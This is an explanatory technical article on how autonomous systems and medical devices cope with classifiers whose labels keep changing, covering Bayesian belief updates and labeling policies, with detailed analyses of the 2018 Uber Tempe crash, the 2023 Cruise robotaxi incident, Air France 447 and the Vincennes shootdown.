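# Making safe decisions when an upstream classifier keeps changing its label

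## How a changing label reaches an action

Many autonomous machines work in stages. One component finds and labels objects in the sensor data, later components estimate where those objects are heading, and the last ones choose and carry out an action. Self-driving cars are the best-known example, but drones, delivery robots and some medical implants are built similarly. Every stage after labeling depends on the label. If a classifier labels one object a cyclist, then a pedestrian, then a cyclist again within a second, the later stages receive conflicting labels for an object that hasn't changed, and the machine must still act. An Uber test car's classifier switched labels in this way in the seconds before the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

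### From sensor to brake

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the general scheme as a see-think-act cycle. In a self-driving car, those steps split into about six stages. A typical system produces something like the following for a cyclist crossing the road ahead (the figures are invented).

| Stage | What it passes on |
|---|---|
| Detection | A box around something 30 metres ahead |
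| Classification | Cyclist 0.55, pedestrian 0.40, car 0.05 |
| Tracking | Object 17: "cyclist", present position, speed and direction, positions over the past two seconds |
| Prediction | A path that crosses the car's lane in three seconds |
| Planning | A speed that lets the cyclist cross first |
| Control | Brake pressure |

The three numbers in the classification row are class probabilities, one for each class on a fixed list, and they sum to one. The top label is the class with the highest probability at a given moment, here "cyclist". Class switching is a change in the top label for an object that has not changed. The tracking row describes a track, which is the system's running record of one object's identity, past positions and estimated motion. To keep that record, the tracker must match new detections to existing tracks, a step called data association.

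The predictor usually doesn't receive the classifier's probabilities. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the typical interface as carrying only the most likely state estimate for each object, even though many trackers also compute the estimate's uncertainty. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, a survey by Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), notes that prediction also typically takes only the most likely class, which causes errors with look-alikes such as bicycles and motorcycles. A predictor that receives only the class can't distinguish an object labeled a cyclist with probability 0.55 from one labeled with probability 0.99.

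Systems are built this way partly because a list of objects with one label and one position each is compact, and an engineer can read it when something goes wrong. It also lets separate teams build perception and prediction in parallel, which has been the dominant practice since the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a US government race for driverless vehicles. The standard prediction datasets reinforce the habit because they contain clean, curated object histories, so prediction methods are never tested on wrong labels. However, Wang and colleagues explain that thresholds and hard matching discard information that later stages cannot recover. Ivanovic and colleagues found that the resulting forecasts are frequently overconfident, so a car may compute more free space than it has.

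A label often determines which motion model is used downstream. In their experiments, Ivanovic and colleagues filtered vehicle positions with a model of a steered object and pedestrian positions with a model of a point that can change direction instantly. In their forecaster, the classes of two road users also determine how close they must be before one influences the other. In a similar system, a switch from "cyclist" to "pedestrian" can change both the shape of the forecast and the list of neighbours that affect it, even if the measured position stays the same.

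Whether a wrong label affects an action depends partly on chance, because the stages run at different speeds and each uses the newest output of the others. Gammelli and colleagues describe a drone whose object detector runs about 30 times a second, its trajectory planner about 10 times and its flight controller about 200 times. If the planner reads only the newest label, it picks up roughly one in three. It may miss a wrong label that lasts a single frame, or it may base its plan on that label for the next tenth of a second.

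Some current systems pass more than bare labels. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that exchange learned embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network uses internally, alongside explicit objects and their attributes. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla is pursuing a camera-only, end-to-end design, in which a single model handles everything from sensor data to driving. Such designs avoid the bottleneck, at least in principle, but they are harder to inspect. Waymo keeps its explicit objects partly so that it can check the system's output for safety while the car is driving.

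### Beliefs and how evidence moves them

A hypothesis is one complete explanation of the observations, such as "this is a cyclist" or "these two detections are the same object". A belief is a probability distribution that the system keeps over hypotheses and updates as observations arrive. The class probabilities for one camera frame may reflect only that frame, so they are not yet a belief in this sense.

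Bayes' rule gives the update. For a hypothesis h and a new observation z,

P(h | z) = P(z | h) × P(h) / P(z)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of h before the observation. P(z | h) is the likelihood, the probability of getting this observation if h is true. P(z) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. The result, P(h | z), is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next observation.

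A system's belief can change gradually even when the classifier's label flips. Suppose the system assigns a probability of 0.8 to cyclist and 0.2 to pedestrian, and the classifier then outputs "pedestrian". Suppose also that, in tests, the classifier gave this label to 30 percent of frames that showed a cyclist and 90 percent of frames that showed a pedestrian. The products are 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for cyclist and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for pedestrian. Dividing each by their sum, 0.42, gives 0.57 and 0.43, so cyclist is still more likely. A second "pedestrian" lowers the probability of cyclist to 0.31. If the next label is "cyclist", which the classifier gives to 70 percent of cyclist frames and 10 percent of pedestrian frames, that raises it to 0.76.

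Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that, given the true class, errors in different frames are independent. If the cyclist's angle to the camera makes every frame look like a pedestrian, ten frames carry little more information than one. The formula would still multiply the odds by three each time, and after ten "pedestrian" labels the odds in favour of pedestrian would exceed 14,000 to one.

### Four reasons a label changes

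Sometimes a label changes because the observation is poor. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of traffic-sign recognition on in-vehicle hardware, lists motion blur, partial occlusion, sudden changes of light and slightly shifted detection boxes among the sources of frame-by-frame noise. In *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026), a classifier initially mislabeled one rabbit as a swan and as a cat, and its label for another animal flickered between horse and three species of deer. Such errors tend to differ from frame to frame, so pooling frames cancels many of them. Linking each animal's detections across frames improved classification on all three of the study's datasets without retraining the classifier.

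Pooling does much less when the evidence fits two classes. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a system that measures road users with laser scanners mounted along a street. It classified 47 of 48 valid tracks correctly. The exception was a cyclist riding straight at the scanner, who looked about as wide as a pedestrian from that angle. The paper suggests using more memory of each track's past labels to correct drifting classifications. That could help with a vehicle whose measured size is still growing as it comes into view, but probably not with this cyclist, who was already labeled "pedestrian" for most of the track. More frames from the same angle would be just as ambiguous. A different view or a different kind of measurement would help. Until one is available, it would help to choose an action that is acceptable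 whether the road user is a cyclist or a pedestrian.

A label may also change because the object itself has changed, as when a cyclist gets off and walks. A heart rhythm can change in the same way while it is being treated by an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator, a device that measures the time between heartbeats and treats dangerously fast rhythms. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that a short burst of pacing pulses can often end. Ventricular fibrillation is a chaotic rhythm that needs a shock. *Utility of using far-field R-wave signals in the detection of fatal ventricular arrhythmia* describes a patient whose tachycardia was diagnosed correctly but turned into fibrillation after the second burst of pacing. The device, which was also missing some of the beats, failed to diagnose the change and delivered two more bursts before it gave a shock, which worked.

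The Bayes filter, the standard recursive form of the rule, allows for real changes by adding a prediction step before each update. This step moves some probability from each state to those it could have changed into. Suppose the belief stands at 0.999 for tachycardia and each new reading is three times as likely under fibrillation. Without the prediction step, it takes seven such readings for fibrillation to become the likelier diagnosis. If the filter assumes a 2 percent chance at each step that tachycardia has become fibrillation, it takes four. That assumption also makes the belief more sensitive to noise, so the percentage has to be based on how often real changes happen.

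Finally, the object may belong to none of the classes. Class probabilities sum to one over a fixed list, so if the list has no entry for a mattress tumbling across a motorway, the classifier must divide its probability among wrong classes, and the most probable one may change whenever the mattress turns. More evidence does not help, because Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of a class that is not on the list. The usual response is to add an "unknown" class and fall back on the object's position, size and speed, which the sensors can measure without classifying it. Wang and colleagues point to occupancy grids, which record which parts of space are full rather than which objects fill them. Grids represent irregular shapes well, but they lose the identity of individual objects and need much more computation.

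These causes can look identical from the labels alone. A run of "cyclist, cyclist, pedestrian, pedestrian" could come from a smeared lens, a bad angle, a rider dismounting, or a person on a kick scooter, for whom the classifier has no class. The responses also conflict, because waiting for more labels to filter out noise delays the recognition of a real change.

### Three policies

A system designer can respond to changing labels in three broad ways. The simplest is to act on the latest top label. The system then reacts immediately to real changes, but also to false ones caused by a blurred frame. If the label determines which motion model is used, the forecast jumps with every switch, and the planner may brake, release and brake again.

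Another policy is a state reset, in which the system discards or stops using the track's history when the label changes and starts a new track. This is partly reasonable, because a history interpreted with a cyclist's motion model may mislead if the object is really a car. But most of the discarded information did not depend on the label. A single position measurement doesn't give velocity, so the new track starts with almost no information about where the object is going. Many trackers also wait for several detections before they confirm a new track. If a tracker requires three hits in five frames and the label changes every two frames, a system that resets each time will never confirm the object.

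*ADPerf* (2025), a study of delays in self-driving software, shows how losing an obstacle's history can disrupt later stages. When the system was overloaded, it dropped camera or lidar frames, and the tracker removed some obstacles after more than a second without a detection. When those obstacles reappeared, they had no past positions, so the system predicted their paths poorly. The mismatch between predicted and detected positions triggered replanning so often that the car froze. The cause here was dropped frames rather than a changed label, but a reset after a label change would deprive the prediction stage of the same information.

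The remaining policy is to maintain a belief about the object's class and update it over time. The track keeps its positions and speed when the label changes, the class probabilities combine evidence over time, and the planner considers every explanation that is still plausible. This takes more computation, since each object may need several forecasts, and it requires a planner that can use them and likelihoods that are roughly right.

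Defibrillators apply these policies where the possible errors are a late shock and a needless one. *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific* (Zanker, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) gives 160 and 200 beats a minute as the standard thresholds for the tachycardia and fibrillation zones, so a heart beating at about 200 can repeatedly cross the border between the two diagnoses. The device opens an episode only when 8 of the last 10 intervals are fast enough for a zone, and keeps it open while at least 6 are. This is hysteresis, a rule that requires more evidence to change a label than to keep it. If the count falls below 6, that zone's timer resets to zero. But a beat fast enough for the fibrillation zone also counts as fast in the tachycardia zone, so the tachycardia timer can keep running when the fibrillation timer resets.

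Earlier Medtronic devices counted beats in the tachycardia and fibrillation ranges separately. According to the patent *Method and apparatus for detection and treatment of tachycardia and fibrillation*, a beat in the fibrillation range left the tachycardia counter unchanged, and a single slow beat reset that counter to zero. If the device needed 16 tachycardia beats and the rhythm alternated strictly between the two ranges, reaching that count would take about 32 beats. The fibrillation counter, which covered only a fixed number of recent beats, would level off at half of them. The patent improves on this by adding the two counts. Once the total passes a threshold and enough of the beats fall in the fibrillation range, the device uses the most recent beats to choose between the diagnoses. The combined count keeps the evidence that both diagnoses share, that the heart is beating dangerously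 fast, although it is not a probability distribution.

Pooling the counts can also cause an unnecessary shock. Wolpert, Jung and colleagues (1997) reported a patient with sinus tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts from the heart's normal pacemaker. The rate lay in the tachycardia zone, which the device was only supposed to monitor, but a few isolated beats registered as fast enough for fibrillation. These beats and those in the tachycardia zone together met the threshold for the combined count, and the device delivered a shock. Wolpert and colleagues judged the risk of such a shock to be low but unpredictable.

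## The 2018 Tempe crash, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving software. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The road was dry, the street lights were on and the speed limit was 45 mph. The car was in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was crossing from its left to its right, 380 feet (116 metres) from the nearest crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

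### What the car recorded

NTSB investigators built this timeline from the car's logs. The first label came from radar and the later ones from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The system used the label "other" for objects it could not identify.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
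| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
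| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead, where two left-turn lanes begin to form. By 3.9 seconds before impact she had entered the lane next to the car's, and by 1.5 seconds she was partly in the car's lane. At that moment the classifier labelled her "other", so the software treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

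The car had slowed slightly by then, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the software planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had looked up about a second before impact, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

After most label changes, the software predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. When a "vehicle" or "bicycle" label lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would move along the lane with the traffic. She was walking across the road the whole time, but none of the recorded predictions showed her crossing it.

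Some accounts of the crash use slightly different numbers. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* gave the car's speed at first detection as 43 mph and put the start of the emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact. The final report revised both figures.

### How the design rules combined

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally assigned the goal of continuing along that lane. When a label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to generate new paths, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical study used in the final report. The system tracked Herzberg until the crash, but each label change reset the prediction stage, which started again without her earlier positions.

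The software assigned no goal to objects labeled "other" because it had no basis for predicting where an unidentified object was going. It treated them as stationary and counted one as a possible obstacle only if the object was already directly in the car's path.

The software didn't assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either. It could still predict that such a person would cross the road, but only from their measured velocity and while it continuously labeled them a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label.

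Each rule has some rationale. For example, many unidentified objects beside a road are stationary. But together the rules made a correct prediction very unlikely for someone whose label kept switching between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Even the emergency at 1.2 seconds arose because the software had just relabeled her a bicycle and given her a goal in the car's own lane, where she already was, and not because it had predicted that she would cross.

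The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so limiting it makes the brakes come on gradually. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. If the danger remained, the software braked up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually.

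Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The operator got no warning when the delay began. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* described an alert at that point, but the NTSB's timeline places the alarm one second later, when the delay ended.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize between competing commands.

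### The last moment to brake

The braking limits make it possible to work out when the software needed to act. Suppose the car is travelling at 45 mph, or 20.1 m/s, and must stop completely before reaching Herzberg. At a jerk of 5 m/s³, the deceleration takes 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². During that time the car loses

½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s

and travels

20.1 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) / 6 = 28.14 − 2.29 = 25.85 m.

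It is then moving at 15.2 m/s. Braking from that speed at a constant 7 m/s² takes another

15.2² / (2 × 7) = 16.50 m.

The total stopping distance is about 42 metres. A car at 20.1 m/s covers that distance in 2.1 seconds, so braking had to begin about 2.1 seconds before impact. Without the jerk limit, the full 7 m/s² would have been available immediately, and the car would have needed only 29 metres to stop and could have started braking 0.7 seconds later.

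The radar detected Herzberg 3.5 seconds before this deadline, but the software didn't register an emergency until 0.9 seconds after it. When the deadline passed, the software was classifying her as "bicycle" and predicting that she would continue along the neighbouring lane.

The deadline was also the last moment when the car could stop within its normal braking limits. Stopping any later required harder braking than those limits allowed, so the software would treat the situation as an emergency and withhold braking for a second, after which a full stop would require even harder braking. A small delay in predicting her path could therefore change the car's response from a complete stop to almost no braking.

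Avoiding a collision doesn't always require a full stop, because slowing down gives a pedestrian more time to get clear. Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and crossing angle. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. The car missed her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked. But the NTSB also cites a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, in which a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

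Even 1.2 seconds before impact, stopping was just about physically possible. The recorded speeds imply that the car was then about 22 metres from Herzberg. Police tests found that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

### Did the changing label cause the death?

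A common explanation for the crash is that the label kept changing. According to IEEE Spectrum, the car treated Herzberg as a new object each time her classification changed, so it could not determine that a collision was likely and did not slow down. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security research, also lists repeated misclassification first in its summary of the crash, followed by the disabled emergency braking and the inattentive operator.

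The label changed repeatedly while Herzberg walked steadily across the road, and the software stopped using her past positions after each change. The width of the lanes and the times at which she reached them suggest that she was walking at between 5 and 6 feet (about 1.7 metres) per second. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the car had been detecting her for 1.7 seconds, and she had moved about 10 feet sideways. A predictor that continued this movement in a straight line would have placed her in the car's lane when the car arrived, and could have identified the danger almost two seconds before the braking deadline.

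It is less clear that Uber's predictor would have done so if it had kept her history. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle" and the software could again use her recent positions. She moved more than 5 feet sideways in that second, yet the software still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The braking deadline fell within that second. The goal attached to "bicycle" still seems to have outweighed her actual movement. *NTSB Investigations Addressing ADAS Technologies* (Poland, 2022) also lists as a problem that the system relied more on an object's classification than on its previous position to determine where it was heading. Three seconds of history might have outweighed the goal, but the published documents do not settle this.

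The software treated any object labeled "other" as stationary, and it gave the pedestrian that label for at least 1.3 of the 4 seconds between the first lidar detection and the emergency. The reset does not explain the predictions made during that time. If the label had stayed at "other" throughout, there would have been no further resets, and the software would still have predicted that she was standing still. A steady "pedestrian" label would have allowed it to predict a crossing from her measured velocity. A stable label would therefore have helped only if it was correct or if its rules allowed for someone crossing the road.

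Accounts differ on whether the system could have labeled Herzberg a pedestrian where she was crossing. IEEE Spectrum reported that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk, and Poland's slides also describe a missing classification. According to the analysis in the NTSB's final report, the system could identify pedestrians but could not assign them the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. This explanation fits the design rules better. If it is correct, adding the missing goal would not have helped by itself, because the software never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian.

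Action suppression began too late to explain why the car failed to stop within its normal limits. It mainly affected the severity of the impact. If the software had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact under its existing jerk limit, the car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph, because braking force would still have been building at impact. With the higher jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, and the same maximum deceleration of 7 m/s², the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. Both estimates use the recorded speeds and assume that Herzberg kept walking at the same pace.

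The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was that the operator failed to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. Her last downward glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds. Four days after the crash, police drove the same car slowly towards an officer who stood with a bicycle on Herzberg's likely path, under the same lighting. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet (194 metres) away.

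The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the system's first detection, or at least 2.1 seconds before impact. The 2.1 seconds matches the software's deadline only by coincidence. It is how long the car takes to stop from 44 mph at 0.92 g. The car travels only about 21 metres while stopping, a distance it covers in 1.1 seconds at full speed. An attentive operator could therefore have started braking about a second later than the NTSB calculated, which strengthens its conclusion that she would probably have had enough time.

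Uber had made the operator the main safeguard against failures of its software, but people are bad at watching an automated system that rarely fails. The NTSB calls the resulting loss of attention "automation complacency". About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and its supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the operator-facing cameras. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*, Uber trained operators to deal with jaywalkers and to keep their hands and feet hovering over the controls. Uber thus knew that people would cross outside crosswalks, but it relied on the operator to handle a situation its software did not fully allow for.

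The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to address complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB left label changes out of its statement of probable cause but covered them in a separate finding that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its system's known limitations, including an inability to classify Herzberg correctly and predict her path. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, describing the actions of both the software and the operator as symptoms of an ineffective safety culture.

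These explanations are compatible, because an accident can have several causes and removing any one of them might have prevented it. *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (2020) represents the crash as a diagram with one path to the accident through the driver and another through the developers' decision to disable emergency braking. The label changes would belong on a third path, through the failed predictions. They probably helped use up the 3.5 seconds in which the car could have stopped within its own limits, but only because of the rules Uber had attached to labels. The label changes led to Herzberg's death because the operator and the emergency braking also failed to protect her.

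### Uber's fix and its re-simulation

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with a modified system. The software now used all of an object's past positions to predict its path, even after a label change. It could also predict that a pedestrian intended to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression, raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³ and allowed emergency braking even when it could reduce the force of a collision but not prevent it. It changed the frequency of its own radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

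Keeping past positions addresses the reset directly, and tracking filters that carry an object's motion across label changes are an established way to do it. Removing the one-second delay is harder to assess, because the delay limited the consequences of false alarms. Uber reported no increase in false alarms afterwards, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. Under the new jerk limit, a car at that speed can stop in about 11 metres, so it has much more time to confirm a hazard before it must brake than a car at 45 mph. Uber's result is therefore weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur at the speed of the Tempe crash.

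At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software to see how the changes would have affected the crash. Uber reported that the new version correctly identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact, which would have prevented the collision. That is almost two seconds before the braking deadline calculated under the old limits.

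The result suggests that the new software could have handled this crossing. It does not show how much keeping past positions contributed, because the new software also got the label right. If the label stayed at "pedestrian" after 4.5 seconds, the new rule had no further label changes to deal with. The simulation might have ended the same way with the old reset in place. According to the NTSB's technical study, the new version also contained changes the study does not list, and Uber had altered how the system combined data from its sensors.

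Some of the changes also depend on one another. The new crossing goal has no effect on an object labeled a bicycle. Removing action suppression makes no difference if the car has begun to brake 4 seconds before impact. Past positions may not help with an object labeled "other" if the software still assumes such objects are stationary. A simulation that includes every change could succeed because of one of them or because of a particular combination.

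To isolate the effect of the reset, Uber could have run the old software on the recorded detections and the original sequence of labels, changing only the rule that discarded an object's past positions when its label changed. If the software then predicted the crossing more than 2.1 seconds before impact, keeping the history would have been enough for the car to stop within its old limits. If it still predicted that Herzberg would travel along the lane, the goals it assigned to objects would also have needed to change. The NTSB reports don't describe such a run. Testing every combination of four of the changes (past positions, the crossing goal, action suppression and the jerk limit) would take 16 runs.

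Researchers have since built tools for this kind of question. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) presents a method for analyzing a car's decision-making software after a crash by changing one fact at a time. One simulated example tests whether the car would have braked less sharply if its sensors had mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) replays simulated failures with only the planner changed, to see whether a different planner could have avoided them. It restarts each simulation only a minimum reaction time before the failure, so that the rest of the scenario stays the same. A test of the reset at Tempe would have to start much earlier, at the first detection 5.6 seconds before impact, because the software had already stopped using some of Herzberg's tracking history by the time the car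 needed to brake.

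## Other accidents with unstable, lost or stuck identifications

At Tempe, the system kept changing its label for the same pedestrian. An identification can also fail by dropout, when the label or track disappears for a while although the object is still there, or by undue persistence, when a system or crew keeps a wrong identification despite later evidence against it. The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure can make another worse. For example, locking a label prevents switching but also preserves a wrong label.

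### A pedestrian the software lost

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes, and published a redacted copy of the analysis along with a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with regulators (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines scattered through the two documents into one.

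| Seconds from the taxi's impact | What the software registered | What the taxi did |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | Pedestrian, correctly classified and tracked | Held about 17.6 mph as the Nissan hit her |
| −2.0 | Track lost; classification and tracking then came and went | Began to speed up gently half a second later |
| −0.78 | Still intermittent as she landed in the taxi's lane | Continued at 18.4 mph |
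| −0.3 | Last correct "pedestrian" label | Continued to speed up |
| −0.25 | Occupied space ahead, unidentified | Began to brake and steer right, from 19.1 mph |
| 0 | A collision, judged to be from the side | Hit her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.8 | Side collision; not yet in an acceptable place to stop | Stopped for a twentieth of a second, then began to pull over |
| 5.8 | Mismatch between the wheel speeds | Began a stop that it completed three seconds later |

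The software had tracked the pedestrian without trouble for 35 seconds before the Nissan reached her. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan pointed to a collision, but the planner checked only whether either path would conflict with the taxi's. The dropout began after the Nissan hit her, while she was tumbling over its bonnet and roof.

The taxi finally braked because of a fallback that needed no label. The software detected that something occupied the space ahead and braked without identifying it. This fallback was more cautious than Uber's rule for unidentified objects at Tempe, but it triggered so late that the taxi had slowed by only half a mile per hour when it hit her.

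It is less certain that the dropout caused the late braking. Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have avoided contact. Koopman's reading is that the taxi behaved as if it had forgotten a pedestrian whom a car had just struck a few feet away. Exponent named a different contributing factor, the software's failure to anticipate that she might end up in the taxi's lane. The software might have failed to anticipate this even with an unbroken track, because its prediction stage would also have needed to allow for a car throwing a person sideways. Exponent added that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This seems to conflict with its own calculation, since the Nissan hit her two seconds before the last moment to brake.

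Exponent was much more certain about what happened after the collision. The taxi used its object tracks from the moment before impact to work out where it had been hit. The pedestrian was then so close that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar sensors, which detected only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane. The track therefore placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it. The software treated a side collision as less severe than a frontal one, so the taxi pulled over out of traffic instead of making an emergency stop. Exponent called this misjudgement the root cause of the second movement. A map error contributed, because the taxi was already in the outermost lane and would have stayed there if the map had marked the lane's edge correctly.

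Exponent explicitly ruled out the unstable label as a cause of the pullover. After a collision, Cruise's software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable road user, labeled or not, so losing the label "pedestrian" did not affect the response. The response changed because the software lost her position. Even perfect smoothing of the class probabilities would not have kept the car from dragging her if the track had stayed as inaccurate.

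The software also kept its side-collision judgement when it should have dropped it. The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. Her body resisted the car's motion until a wheel spun. The taxi stopped because its wheel speeds no longer matched, which it treated as a vehicle fault. It never recognized that someone was underneath. Koopman argues that because a pedestrian had just been struck nearby and then lost to tracking, the taxi should have stayed still until a remote operator approved any movement. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

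According to Cruise's recall notice, the problem could arise after a collision with any pedestrian who was low on the ground in the vehicle's path.

### A stall warning that fell silent

A warning can also stop. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

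The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, even though the stall had deepened. The warning depended on sensors that measure the angle of the airflow, and the aircraft's computers rejected those readings whenever all the measured airspeeds were below 60 knots. The rule makes sense because the sensors need enough airflow to work and a parked or taxiing aircraft should not give a stall warning. But the aircraft had reached such an extreme angle that the measured speeds fell below the limit in flight. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the measured speeds rose enough for the computers to accept the readings again, and the warning came back.

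Silence could mean either that the aircraft was not stalled or that the computers could no longer detect a stall. In a Bayes filter, a missing measurement changes the belief only through the prediction step, so a high probability of a stall would have stayed high. A cockpit warning that held its last valid state, or a separate indication that stall detection was unavailable, would have distinguished the two cases.

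The crew never identified the stall, and they failed to respond correctly to nearly a minute of uninterrupted warning before it fell silent. The BEA's explanations included the pilots' limited exposure to stalls in training, brief early warnings that they could have taken for false alarms, and possible confusion with flying too fast. It did not treat the silence as the main explanation for the crash, but it did recommend that regulators review how stall warnings work when measured speeds are very low. The silence plausibly made it harder for the crew to recover from a misunderstanding that had begun earlier, though nobody can say whether they would have understood a continuous warning.

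### An airliner labeled as a fighter

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had labeled the airliner an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had taken off from an airport that military aircraft also used. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), about seven minutes passed from first radar detection to missile impact, and the captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

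The F-14 label came from one signal attached to the wrong aircraft. Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio interrogations with a code, and a reply in "Mode II" indicates a military aircraft. The ship's identification supervisor selected flight 655 on his console as it left the airport and saw a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. But his equipment picked up replies from a fixed area, which he had to move by hand to follow the selected aircraft. He left it near the airport for almost 90 seconds. The investigators concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, and that the day's atmospheric conditions could have carried the signal unusually far. Flight 655 sent only its assigned civilian code.

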